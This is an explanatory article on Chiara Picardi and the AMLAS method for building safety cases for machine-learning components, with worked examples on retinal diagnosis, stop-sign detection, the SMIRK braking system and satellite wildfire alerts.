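# Chiara Picardi and AMLAS: Safety Cases for Machine Learning

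## Chiara Picardi and the argument patterns behind AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe enough to use inside a larger system, such as a car or a hospital robot. Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson, Chiara Picardi, Yan Jia, Radu Calinescu and Ibrahim Habli published the first version from the University of York in 2021, as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Developers who follow the method produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Much of AMLAS comes from papers published in 2019 and 2020 with Picardi as first author, and that work started with a system for diagnosing eye disease.

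### Picardi's career and views

Picardi worked on medical AI before she moved into safety. In her York doctoral thesis in electronic engineering, *Characterization of neurological disorders using evolutionary algorithms* (Picardi, 2018), she looked for ways to help doctors diagnose Parkinson's disease and dystonia, neither of which has an objective clinical test. She used evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate classifiers, keep the better ones and vary them over successive rounds. The results for Parkinson's disease were encouraging, but she judged those for dystonia unsatisfactory.

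She then worked as a researcher in York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which studied how to show that robots and autonomous systems are safe. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, funds the work with a £13.9 million grant for 2017 to 2028, according to its *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*. The programme's successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, opened in April 2024. AMLAS was the first guidance from the programme's core research, according to the University of York's *Foundational research pillars*.

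In *Collaborating across disciplines to improve the safety assurance of autonomous systems*, an undated University of York interview, Picardi says she had been in the programme from the beginning. She describes her work on DAISY, a robot for the first assessment of patients arriving at a hospital emergency department. DAISY asks about symptoms and family history, measures blood pressure and temperature, and sends a senior doctor a report with suggestions for treatment and further examinations. An emergency consultant supplied the medical knowledge the engineers lacked, and York's law school also took part. Picardi thinks computer scientists cannot design a hospital robot without knowing the clinical work and the laws and standards around it. She also wants to involve the wider community more in design, though she concedes this is not easy. In a project with disabled young people, the participants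 pointed out factors the researchers had not considered.

Her publications suggest that she has since moved to industry. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AMLAS, still listed her at York in June 2025. Two later papers list her at Fujitsu Research of Europe, and a bibliographic database entry, *Chiara Picardi*, has the York and Fujitsu papers under one author. Both Fujitsu papers deal with teams of AI agents that run on large language models. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in conference proceedings in May 2026, logs what the agents do and trains small neural networks on those logs to recognise normal behaviour, so that an unusual run raises an alarm. *CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025), with Picardi as joint first author, replaces one agent's output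 at a time with a very different one and measures how much the team's final answer changes. Developers can then put safety filters on only the most influential agents, which cut the delay by 27% in the paper's test.

### Safety cases, and why learned models strain them

Suppose a hospital installs a powered door at its main entrance. One hazard, or potential source of harm, is that the door closes on a patient. The safety case starts from the claim that the door will not injure anyone by closing on them. The engineers then choose a strategy for supporting that claim, perhaps arguing separately about the sensor that detects people and the limiter that caps the closing force. For the limiter, they make a smaller claim, that the force never exceeds a stated value, and support it with measurements from a test report as evidence. The whole argument holds only in a particular context (this entrance,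 with its wheelchairs and trolleys) and under certain assumptions (staff keep the sensor clean).

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard way of drawing such an argument. Claims go in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms and evidence in circles, with arrows from each claim to whatever supports it. The writer keeps splitting claims until each one is small enough for a piece of evidence to settle.

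The next hospital to buy the door will need most of the same argument. An argument pattern is a reusable safety argument with blanks, which GSN users mark with curly brackets, such as {site} and {maximum force}. Filling in the blanks is called instantiating the pattern. Paterson and colleagues think reuse can save effort and spread good practice, but they warn that someone may copy an argument into a setting where it does not hold. Marked blanks at least show the writer where facts about the new system belong.

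Engineers also need reasons to trust the evidence, since a force measurement is unreliable if the gauge was faulty. They give these reasons in a confidence argument, which explains why some element of the main argument deserves trust. For the door, it would cover the gauge's calibration and where on the door the testers placed the gauge. A small mark on the GSN diagram, called an assurance claim point, shows where a confidence argument belongs.

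Safety is harder to assure if the door's simple sensor is replaced with a camera and a neural network that has learned to recognise people. Jia, McDermid and colleagues, in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, trace the difficulty to the sequence behind established safety methods, which runs from requirements to design to code to testing. In hand-written software, an assessor can follow a requirement down to the code that is supposed to meet it. With a neural network, nobody writes code that spells out what a person looks like. Developers instead collect pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image and each y its label, and assume that some unknown function f gives the right label, y = f(x). Training adjusts a function h to reduce the loss, which measures how far h's answers are from the labels. Developers hope that h will also approximate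 f on images that were not used in training.

A single high-definition video frame has over six million values, so no data set comes close to covering the possible images. The average loss can also be low even though h is wrong about most people in wheelchairs, if few of them appear in the data. In effect, the data set partly replaces the specification. An assessor therefore needs reasons to trust the data, but the established methods have no obvious place for those reasons. Developers also train, test and adjust many times before they settle on a model.

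### The retinal-diagnosis papers of 2019

Picardi and her colleagues worked out what those reasons might be by studying a real system. Eye clinics use optical coherence tomography to take three-dimensional scans of the retina. In 2018 Jeffrey De Fauw and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* a system that uses two neural networks to read such scans and recommend one of four levels of referral. The first, a segmentation network, turns the raw scan into a map of the tissues. Its developers trained it on 877 scans that specialists had segmented by hand, plus 152 from another make of scanner. The second, a classification network, uses the tissue map to recommend a referral level and identify any diseases present. They trained it on 14,884 labelled maps from 7,621 patients.

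Picardi and Habli (2019), in *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*, wrote out the argument for this system in GSN, using only what the medical study had reported. They called it an assurance case, a broader term that covers arguments about any property, because the study's evidence concerned diagnostic performance and did not directly address patient safety. The central evidence was a comparison with eight clinicians: four retina specialists with 12 to 21 years of experience and four optometrists with 3 to 15. When the clinicians had only the scans, the system matched the two best specialists and beat the other six clinicians. When the clinicians could also use photographs of the retina and clinical notes, they improved, and the system matched the best five and beat the other three.

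Setting the argument out as a diagram exposed some weak points. Clinicians can look at the tissue map to see part of the basis for a recommendation, but the study had no clear evidence on how far they would accept this, and Picardi and Habli marked that branch as undeveloped. Clinicians have no comparable view of how the classification network works. Another branch contains the claim that the tissue maps do not depend on the make of scanner. The evidence for it is how well the system separates urgent referrals from the rest, with scores of 99.21% and 99.93% for the two scanners. Those scores measure the final recommendation, not the maps, so the claim depends on an extra inference, which may well be sound but is easy to miss in ordinary prose.

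In the fuller paper of that year, Picardi, Hawkins, Paterson and Habli asked what argument the published results implied for using the system. The argument was very short, with test results directly supporting a claim about performance. The researchers then reviewed it much as a regulator's assessor might, and found six places where an assessor would want more.

Two of the gaps concern what the performance claim means. The first is the clinical setting: all the data came from the referral pathway at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and the companion assurance case limits its claims to that setting because there was no evidence about others. The second is the benchmark. Matching the eight experts is reassuring only if they are a fair sample of the clinicians the system would support, and if expert performance is the right standard. Choosing the standard depends more on clinical judgement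 than on computing, which fits Picardi's insistence on having clinicians in the design team.

The remaining gaps concern how the developers built and tested the system. An assessor would ask why they chose this type of model over others. The training and validation data also need a defence. Three junior graders labelled the 993 validation cases and a senior grader settled disagreements, and someone has to argue that this was good enough. The test data need a defence too, because the 997 cases in the classification network's test set may not represent future patients, even though the developers kept them out of training. Finally, the developers' process needs a defence, since careless training or tuning can undermine a sound design.

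The authors did not call these gaps faults in the medical study. De Fauw and colleagues were writing a research article, which did not have to include a safety case. The gaps appear once someone wants to rely on the article to make a decision about patients.

The resulting pattern keeps the performance claim at the top and the test results beneath it, and adds five assurance claim points. At each point, the developer must provide a confidence argument. For example, the developer must justify the choice of benchmark and give evidence for that justification. Five points can cover six gaps because gaps can share a point. How developers trained a model, for instance, is part of the case for trusting the model, and the 2020 version of the pattern includes it there.

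A close reading of a published system is a good way to find missing arguments, and other readers can check the findings against the same article. But it gives no evidence that developers who fill the gaps build safer systems. Testing that would require something like having two sets of teams build the same component, with only one set using the pattern, and then counting the dangerous errors. There is also a risk that a diagram will look complete even though the evidence at all five points is weak. Somebody has to judge that evidence, and Picardi and Habli were not very confident about this step. They noted that there was no agreement on what is good enough for medical machine learning, and they worried that regulators might lack the skills to challenge what developers submit.

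### The 2020 paper: from performance to safety requirements

A year later Picardi, Paterson, Hawkins, Calinescu and Habli revised the pattern in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* and added a process for producing the evidence. Most importantly, they replaced the top claim, that the model performs well, with the claim that it satisfies its defined ML safety requirements in a defined operating environment.

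In one of their examples, a car's perception system that mistakes an adult for a child makes a much smaller error than one that mistakes an adult for a tree. Two models with identical accuracy could differ greatly in how often they make the dangerous mistake, so a claim about accuracy would not distinguish them. Engineers derive the model's safety requirement from the hazards of the whole vehicle. They analyse those hazards, decide what the vehicle must do to control them, allocate part of that to the ML component, and restate that part in terms that suit a learned model. Here the restated requirement is that the cost function, the quantity that training minimises, should reflect how dangerous each kind of confusion is.

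The argument about the model is therefore only one branch of a larger one. The authors drew three more claims beside it that the system's developers must support: that integrating the component into the system, monitoring it in operation and updating it later each keep its contribution to safety acceptable.

The revised pattern has six assurance claim points, one each for the safety requirements, the operating environment, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification evidence. In 2019 the authors had said little about what a confidence argument should contain, but now they supplied a second pattern for it. The writer takes an artefact such as a data set, lists the properties it should have, and shows which activities secured each one and what evidence they left. The lists of properties came from earlier work by Rob Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson. Data should be relevant,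 complete, balanced and accurate. A model should be performant, robust and interpretable. Verification should be comprehensive, relevant to the context of use, and comprehensible to safety experts who do not know machine learning well.

The worked examples are small, and they vary in how much they pin down:

| Desired property | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data | Include scans from all four models of MRI machine in use in UK hospitals | The training set has scans from all four |
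| Balanced data | Include sufficient images of pedestrians with bicycles, a known cause of failures | Data analysis shows that the group is not under-represented |
| Robust model | Keep accuracy at 0.98 or above with a lens scratch of up to 1 mm | Training images with artificial scratches; test images taken through scratched lenses |

A model can clearly fail the scratch requirement. The MRI requirement is much weaker, since a single scan from each machine would meet it, and the word "sufficient" in the bicycle requirement leaves the developer to decide what is enough. Even the 0.98 figure needs an explanation of why it makes the car acceptably safe. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge the problem in general terms by listing the derivation of ML requirements from hazard analysis as an open challenge. This matters a good deal because, when the top claim is that the model meets its requirements,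 a poor requirement undermines the whole argument beneath that claim.

The process has five phases: requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. In each phase, development and assurance activities run side by side, preferably done by different people. The separation matters most for data. Developers split their data between training and internal tests. Because they keep adjusting the model in response to those tests, the results gradually stop being independent. The assurance team therefore gathers separate verification data, looks for rare and difficult cases, and keeps the set from the developers until the model is final. It may also use formal verification, which can prove mathematically that small changes to an input never change the output, although relating such proofs to realistic images is often hard.

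Developers log every change to the training process and the reason for it. Picardi and colleagues considered it unacceptable in safety-related work to follow the usual practice of varying settings by hand until the results improve. An assessor can use the log to check, for instance, that the team noticed the model memorising its training data and addressed it.

The authors drew the process from existing practice, after discussions with experts at organisations that build such components, so engineers could plausibly follow it. The examples show how someone might fill in individual blanks, but the paper has no complete safety case for a real component, and the authors described their evaluation with partners in healthcare, car-making and manufacturing as still under way. They left deployment largely to future research and did not expect safety-critical systems to use models that keep learning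 in service. When AMLAS appeared the following year, it had six stages instead of five phases, with a new first stage that set the scope of the safety claim.

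## How AMLAS builds a safety case in six stages

The same six authors wrote both main versions of AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues published the guidance in February 2021, a year after Paterson first presented the process at a workshop. Paterson and colleagues published the journal version in 2025. The first five stages are much the same in both, but the authors substantially rewrote the sixth.

AMLAS covers a single ML component that developers train on labelled examples before it goes into service, which is called offline supervised learning. Other engineers must already have analysed the hazards of the whole system and decided how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues therefore tell users not to apply AMLAS without the safety standards for the wider system. Paterson and colleagues exclude generative AI such as large language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning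 Components* (2025) adapts the six stages to systems that learn by trial and error.

In every stage the team produces artefacts and then uses them to fill in an argument pattern. The six completed patterns make up the component's safety case. The stages follow the order of development, but the arguments form a tree with stage 1 at the top:

| Stage | Main inputs | Main claim | Main evidence | Place in the argument |
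|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, environment and component | The component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment | The arguments from stages 2 and 6 | Top of the component's safety case |
| 2. Requirements | Allocated safety requirements | Development of the model satisfies the allocated requirements | Expert review or simulation; the argument from stage 5 | Supports stage 1 |
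| 3. Data | ML safety requirements | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model | Justification of the data requirements; checks on the data | Confidence argument for stage 2 |
| 4. Learning | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data | The development of the model is sufficient | Development log; internal test results | Confidence argument for stage 2 |
| 5. Verification | The model; ML safety requirements; verification data | The model satisfies each ML safety requirement | Test results, formal proofs or both | Supports stage 2 |
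| 6. Deployment | The model; descriptions of the system and environment | The deployed component still satisfies its allocated requirements | Integration tests | Supports stage 1 |

As in the 2020 pattern, AMLAS brings data and training into the safety case through assurance claim points. Good data and careful training cannot show that a model is safe, but they give an assessor more reason to trust the verification results.

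Paterson and colleagues illustrate all six stages with one example, a component that finds stop signs in video from a self-driving car's camera. They report no trained detector and no measurements, and their figures only show what the evidence might look like.

### Scoping and requirements

In stage 1, the team works out which safety requirements the component must meet. These requirements would apply to any technology doing the same job and do not mention machine learning. They can be less strict if another part of the system, or a human, provides a backup, though Hawkins and colleagues point out that people tend to trust automation too much.

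For the stop signs, the team first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. It then estimates how many signs the car will meet, which gives an acceptable chance of missing any one of them. Each sign appears in many video frames, so the car's decision software has several chances to notice it, and the team can restate the target as a share of frames. The distance at which detection must begin depends on the car's maximum speed and its worst-case braking. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements:

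- The component detects a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- The chance of reporting a stop sign that does not exist is below 1% in each frame.
- The component places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement exists because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. The third matters when, for example, a sign on a motorway exit does not apply to traffic staying on the motorway.

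The paper describes this derivation but omits the arithmetic, so readers cannot check that 95% follows from any particular accident rate. The figure is also ambiguous. If it is an average over all frames, a detector could miss about one sign in twenty completely and still pass, and the car would drive through the junction at each missed sign without stopping. A limit applied to each sign separately would prevent this.

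The main claim of stage 1 depends on an explicit assumption that the system's safety engineers identified the right requirements. Evidence for this assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole car. If the engineers overlooked a hazard, the component could be dangerous even if every later stage went well.

In stage 2, the team translates the allocated requirements into ML safety requirements, which must cover at least performance and robustness. It then has to support the claims that the translation is valid and that the model satisfies the ML requirements. Stage 5 addresses the second claim. To support the first, domain experts can review the translation, or engineers can simulate a system that obeys the ML requirements and see whether it behaves safely.

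Paterson and colleagues turn the three stop-sign requirements into a single performance requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the one a human labeller drew. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues explain in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) that average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision is its mean over the classes of object. The two are equal when stop signs are the only class.

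To meet the robustness requirement, the detector must maintain this figure across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

The single figure is convenient because missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes all lower it. But a score of 0.90 does not guarantee detection in 95% of frames. The paper does not include the following calculation, but it shows the problem. Suppose a detector finds 90% of stop signs without any false detections, and cannot find the other 10% at any threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90, and there is no curve beyond that point, so the area is

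1 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.10 = 0.90.

The detector only just meets the ML requirement. But if every test frame contains one sign within 80 metres, it misses the sign in 10% of frames, twice what the safety requirement allows. Without a separate argument that the ML requirements are valid, the safety case could pass a detector that fails the safety requirement.

Raising the limit to 0.95 would help, because precision is never above 1 and average precision therefore cannot exceed the highest recall the detector reaches. But it would not be enough, because average precision covers every confidence threshold, as *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) explains, and a car normally runs its detector at a single threshold. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that standard detection metrics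 ignore how much an object matters for safety, which depends on things like its distance and speed.

Position also needs an argument, because the metric measures overlap between boxes in an image, while the safety requirement is in metres. Paterson and colleagues propose to show that boxes with too little overlap also break the 1.2-metre limit. The safety case needs the converse, that any box that breaks the limit also fails the overlap test.

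The example is simpler here than AMLAS's own guidance, because both versions warn that a single performance measure is rarely enough. It would probably be safer to set separate limits on missed signs, false detections and position errors, all at the confidence threshold the car will use.

### Data

In stage 3 the team writes data requirements, then collects and checks the data. It must argue that the requirements make it possible to develop a suitable model, and that the data meet them. The requirements cover the same four properties as in the 2020 paper.

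Data are relevant if they match the setting in which the component will work. The stop-sign images should resemble those from the car's camera and show signs in use on UK roads. In the example, the images come from Germany and from a different camera, so the team removes signs that do not apply in the UK and argues that the two cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution.

Accuracy here mostly concerns the labels. Each box must enclose the whole stop sign, even if a branch hides part of it. People draw the boxes by hand, so the team trains them first and checks a random sample of their work.

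Balanced data contain enough examples of each class. The road-sign example requires equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code, but some wildlife warnings are rare and speed limits are far too common. The team merges the wildlife signs into one class and discards some of the speed-limit images. Strictly, merging the signs changes the requirement instead of meeting it. That is probably harmless when the hazard is a missed stop sign, but the team would need to justify it.

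Completeness is about conditions: the data should include each class of sign in all the circumstances that the robustness requirement lists. The stop-sign example calls for every viable combination. Paterson and colleagues do not give the total, but multiplying the levels in their table gives

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations, before the team removes impossible ones. Just 100 stop-sign images for each would come to 172,800. Hawkins and colleagues have a similar example with 16,856 combinations of sign, time of day, weather and obscuration. They accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems, and want the team to find the gaps and explain why they are tolerable.

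The stop-sign data has a gap for heavy rain, which the team fills with synthetic images. This improves completeness but raises a question about relevance, because a detector could learn to cope with artificial rain and still struggle with real rain. The 2021 guidance requires the team to identify how its simulation differs from reality and show that the differences do not matter.

As in the 2020 process, the team keeps its verification data separate from the development and internal test data and hides it from the developers. The 2021 guidance adds a reason for hiding it. Developers who know which images a model fails on can fix those failures without fixing the general weakness behind them. How much separation is needed depends on what is at stake. Collecting the verification data from a different hospital may be enough, for example, or the verification engineers may need to belong to another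 organisation.

Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be balanced or complete, because the verification team deliberately collects difficult cases. But their argument pattern applies all four properties to all three data sets, so a team using it would probably have to write separate requirements for its verification data.

### Learning and verification

In stage 4 developers choose a type of model, train many candidates and test them on the internal test data. In the example they pick YOLO, a widely used object detector, and start from a network that an earlier team trained for an autonomous truck. Several candidates pass, so the team compares their rates of missed and false detections and chooses one that no other candidate beats on both. Checking these rates directly would expose the 90% detector described above, provided the team measures them at the threshold the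 car will use.

In the argument for this stage, the internal test results support a claim that the selected model meets the ML safety requirements, and the development log supports claims that the model type, parameters and development process were appropriate. Because the developers write the log, an assessor relies heavily on their account, which makes the independence of the next stage more important.

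Stage 5 begins when the developers hand over a finished model. The verification team must check the model against each ML safety requirement at least once, by testing, formal proof or both. In the safety argument, the team must support a good test score with evidence that the test data are demanding enough, that the test equipment resembles the real platform and that verification was independent of development. If the team uses a formal proof, it must show that the mathematical property captures what the safety requirement means.

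For the stop signs, the team adds images from the extremes of the condition table and images of combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The team gives fog extra attention because the car's sensors work badly in it. They want the detector to be at least as good in fog as a highly competent human driver.

To find the level of fog at which the detector fails, Paterson and colleagues suggest a tool from Paterson, Wu and colleagues' *DeepCert* (2021). It blends each pixel x with a haze colour C:

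x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC.

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a solid block of colour. A test at ε = 0.5 covers only that level. A formal proof can cover every level from 0 to 0.5, but only for the images the team has chosen. In the stop-sign illustration, mean average precision drops below 0.90 once ε exceeds 0.5. The team can argue that the detector is robust enough if normal driving never involves fog denser than that.

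That last step needs more evidence than the example provides. The haze is uniform across the image, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Somebody would also have to relate ε = 0.5 to visibility in metres. A comparison with human drivers would need a separate test in which people looked for the same signs.

DeepCert does have real results, though for much simpler models. Its developers tested six networks that classify small pictures of German speed-limit signs. The most accurate network on clear images, at 98.8%, did worse than one that had scored 98.4% on them when the haze level rose above about 0.7, so accuracy on clear images was a poor guide to the best network for thick haze. For these signs, the developers tried formal proof only on the two smallest networks, with 30 images. According to the 2025 paper, proof methods still cannot handle many networks of the size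 that industry uses. Unlike these classifiers, a detector must also put its boxes in the right place.

If verification fails, the team returns to an earlier stage. For example, if the detector misses too many signs in fog, the team may collect more foggy images and retrain it, or reconsider the robustness requirement. Changing the requirement needs care, because a team under pressure could relax it until the model passes. The team would then have to argue again that the new requirement still satisfies the allocated ones. Developers also learn something about the hidden data from each failure, so the verification team may need new images for the next attempt.

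### Deployment in the 2021 and 2025 versions

A model that passes verification may behave differently in the car. In the example, the onboard computer is the one the developers expected, but it needs a lighter software library. To run there, the model has to store its weights, the numbers it learned in training, at lower precision, which may make it less accurate. The team therefore repeats the verification tests on the car's hardware. It checks the results against the three original requirements as well as the 0.90 score, which gives the team another chance to catch a bad translation from stage 2.

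The 2021 version of stage 6 focuses on how the whole system handles the component's mistakes. The team predicts erroneous inputs and outputs and records them in an erroneous behaviour log. It then argues that the system will detect these errors and respond safely. For instance, if the component briefly stops detecting a pedestrian, the car might assume the person is still there. The team also tests the integrated system in a set of operational scenarios, such as changing lanes or crossing a roundabout, and must justify its choice of scenarios.

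In the 2025 version, the team instead starts by logging its deployment assumptions about hardware, software libraries, sensors and the inputs the component will meet. It checks the actual platform against the log, then writes and carries out an integration test plan. The new argument pattern has three branches: differences between the expected and actual platform do not compromise safety, the integration tests are sufficient, and a process throughout the system's life will deal with any assumption that stops being true. This makes problems like the compressed stop-sign model easier to spot. But the erroneous behaviour log and the operational scenarios no longer appear among the artefacts, so a team that follows only the 2025 diagrams has less prompting to predict specific errors and plan a response to each.

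Both versions include monitoring after deployment, but the later one divides it into online and offline monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component against its safety requirements while it runs, and the system may switch to another component or operating mode if the component violates them. In offline monitoring, people periodically review whether the requirements themselves still make sense. For example, deploying a decision-support system for prostate cancer revealed that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the designers had not foreseen. This led to a review of the original hazard analysis.

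Online monitoring is difficult because nobody labels the images while the car is driving. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, suggest designing monitors for the assumptions and evidence on which the safety case depends. If the safety argument holds only up to a certain density of fog, a moisture sensor can warn when the car is leaving the safe range. Other knowledge can partly replace the missing labels. For example, 30 mph signs are unlikely on British motorways, so if GPS places the car on a motorway, a detection of a 30 mph sign is probably false. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, including Picardi (2024), examine monitors learned from data in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*.

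Developers may respond to a warning by retraining the model, which can invalidate the safety case because even a small change in the data can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably. Repeating all six stages after every update would be expensive. Picardi and her co-authors propose repeating only the parts that the change affects, perhaps by keeping most of the network fixed while retraining the rest. They had not yet worked out how to assure a partly retrained model, and in 2025 Paterson and colleagues wrote that monitoring whether the requirements and evidence stay valid over a system's life was still an open problem.

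## What case studies, a manufacturer review and official uptake show

The stop-sign detector is hypothetical, so it cannot show whether engineers can complete the AMLAS process on a working component. Paterson and colleagues name four projects that tried: an emergency-braking system, a wildfire alert, a treatment adviser for sepsis and a diagnostic tool for prostate cancer. AMLAS authors took part in all of them except the braking system, whose team published its full safety case online.

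### SMIRK, an independent safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The team that built it came from a Swedish research institute, Lund University and four engineering companies, and the project took two years. They believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its York developers. Those developers gave them a workshop, so they had more help than an engineer working from the guidance alone.

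SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When one is less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLO detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, SMIRK checks for anomalies with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder usually rebuilds familiar things well, so a large error suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data, and SMIRK does not brake for it. The check is meant to prevent "ghost braking" for things like traffic cones. The team judged that ghost braking could be fatal because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

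The team deliberately limited the operating environment to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, moving in a straight line at constant speed. They still had to produce all 34 artefacts in the 2021 guidance, and the journal version of the paper is 69 pages long. A system for ordinary roads would also have to cover night, rain, crowds and other vehicles.

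In stage 2, reviewers from the partner organisations each read the requirements specification alone, from an assigned point of view, and then compared notes. Because of this review, the team changed the design by adding two requirements, that SMIRK must detect pedestrians of any size and that it must detect pedestrians of any appearance.

The numerical targets have a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues took the 93% detection target from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked it in a feasibility analysis and system tests. Such tests can show that a target is achievable, but someone still has to argue that a miss rate of up to 7% is acceptable on this road.

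The simulator has eight human figures. The team trained the detector on three of them and kept three others for verification: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Engineers who had no part in developing the model then tested it on 208,884 images:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
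| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone had too many false positives. The anomaly check fixed that, but it also rejected pedestrians, and the number of misses within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972. In the paper's breakdown by distance and pedestrian type, all 2,762 extra misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker. The training figures wore office or casual clothes, so the autoencoder presumably treated him as an anomaly. SMIRK still detected him in 96% of his images and braked in all four system tests that included him. But cars are especially likely to meet road workers, and the team did not include this problem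 in its log of erroneous behaviour, which covers distant children, partly hidden pedestrians and the autoencoder's poor results at close range.

The last row of the table is inconsistent. The written requirement is that 99% of five-frame sequences have no more than one miss, so at most 1% may fail, but the team applied a limit of 3% in the results. SMIRK's failure rate of 2.3% meets only the looser limit, yet the team concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. Perhaps they revised the target and forgot to update one of the figures. Following all six stages did not prevent the mismatch, though outsiders can find it because the team published both numbers.

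The team then ran the complete system through 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before hitting them. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had hardly slowed when it hit them. This is surprising because the two were closing at about 19 metres per second, which left roughly one second to brake, and a car braking hard on dry asphalt loses about 8 metres per second in that time. SMIRK braked as soon as the radar raised its warning, so the detector did not cause any delay, but the radar may have been late.

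Both collisions count as passes because the safety requirement is that SMIRK only has to start braking when a collision is imminent, not prevent the collision. This is reasonable for a driver aid, but it means a safety case for the component can succeed in a test where the car hits somebody. SMIRK also had to ignore spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids in 13 further scenarios, and it never braked for them.

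Borg and colleagues draw three main lessons. The first concerns negative examples, which are objects a detector must learn not to mistake for pedestrians. Real footage is full of them, but a simulator contains only what somebody adds, and the only negative example the team added to the training data was a cylinder. Ignoring a pyramid is therefore weak evidence that SMIRK would ignore a deer or a road sign.

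The second lesson is that people easily misread the test results. For SMIRK, a detection counts as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes is at least half of the total area they cover. If the detector finds a distant child but draws the box badly, the result counts as a false positive, even though braking would be the right response. The team spent a lot of time making sure its own members understood this, and it recommends internal training.

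The third concerns the formula that ranks candidate models. YOLO's default formula gives most of the weight to how precisely the boxes fit. The team replaced it with a simpler score that requires only the 50% overlap, because this was easier to explain in a safety case. A team could also give weight to performance on particular groups, such as children. Whoever writes the formula decides which errors matter most, so Borg and colleagues think the whole team should agree on it.

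The companies were also very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the project largely removed the record of which partner had done what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their work. The same reluctance could be a serious obstacle to open safety cases for commercial products, where the liability would be real.

### Applications by AMLAS authors

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies the six stages to a planned group of eight small satellites. Hawkins and Picardi are AMLAS authors, and their two co-authors worked for Craft Prospect, a space company in Glasgow. A neural network on each satellite looks for fires and sends a text alert to the ground. An alert is about 5 kilobytes, compared with 20.4 megabytes for a full image, so it can be sent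 before everything else in the queue.

The team identified two hazards: the emergency services miss a fire, or they go to a fire that does not exist and are unavailable for a real one. From these they derived four requirements for the alert service:

- It locates a fire to within 200 metres.
- It informs the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting.
- It identifies 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area.
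- It raises no more false alarms than an existing satellite service, which averages 52 a month.

The team did not allocate the three-hour limit to the ML component because it depends mainly on how often a satellite passes overhead and how quickly it can transmit, which is a good example of what the scoping stage is for. The 95% figure similarly leaves out any fire that the instrument never captured. The University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* gives practical advice from a space project called ACTIONS on using AMLAS for fire detection in orbit and for mapping burnt land on the ground.

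AMLAS was harder to apply to the sepsis project because it was written for supervised learning, and the project's system, the AI Clinician, uses reinforcement learning. The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and Gordon, 2022) describes the work, and the team included two AMLAS authors, Jia and Habli. The team defined four clinical hazards from expert opinion and earlier research, turned them into a set of unsafe scenarios, and penalised the system during training for unsafe choices. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands*, the system arrived at a different treatment strategy that was still appropriate but safer.

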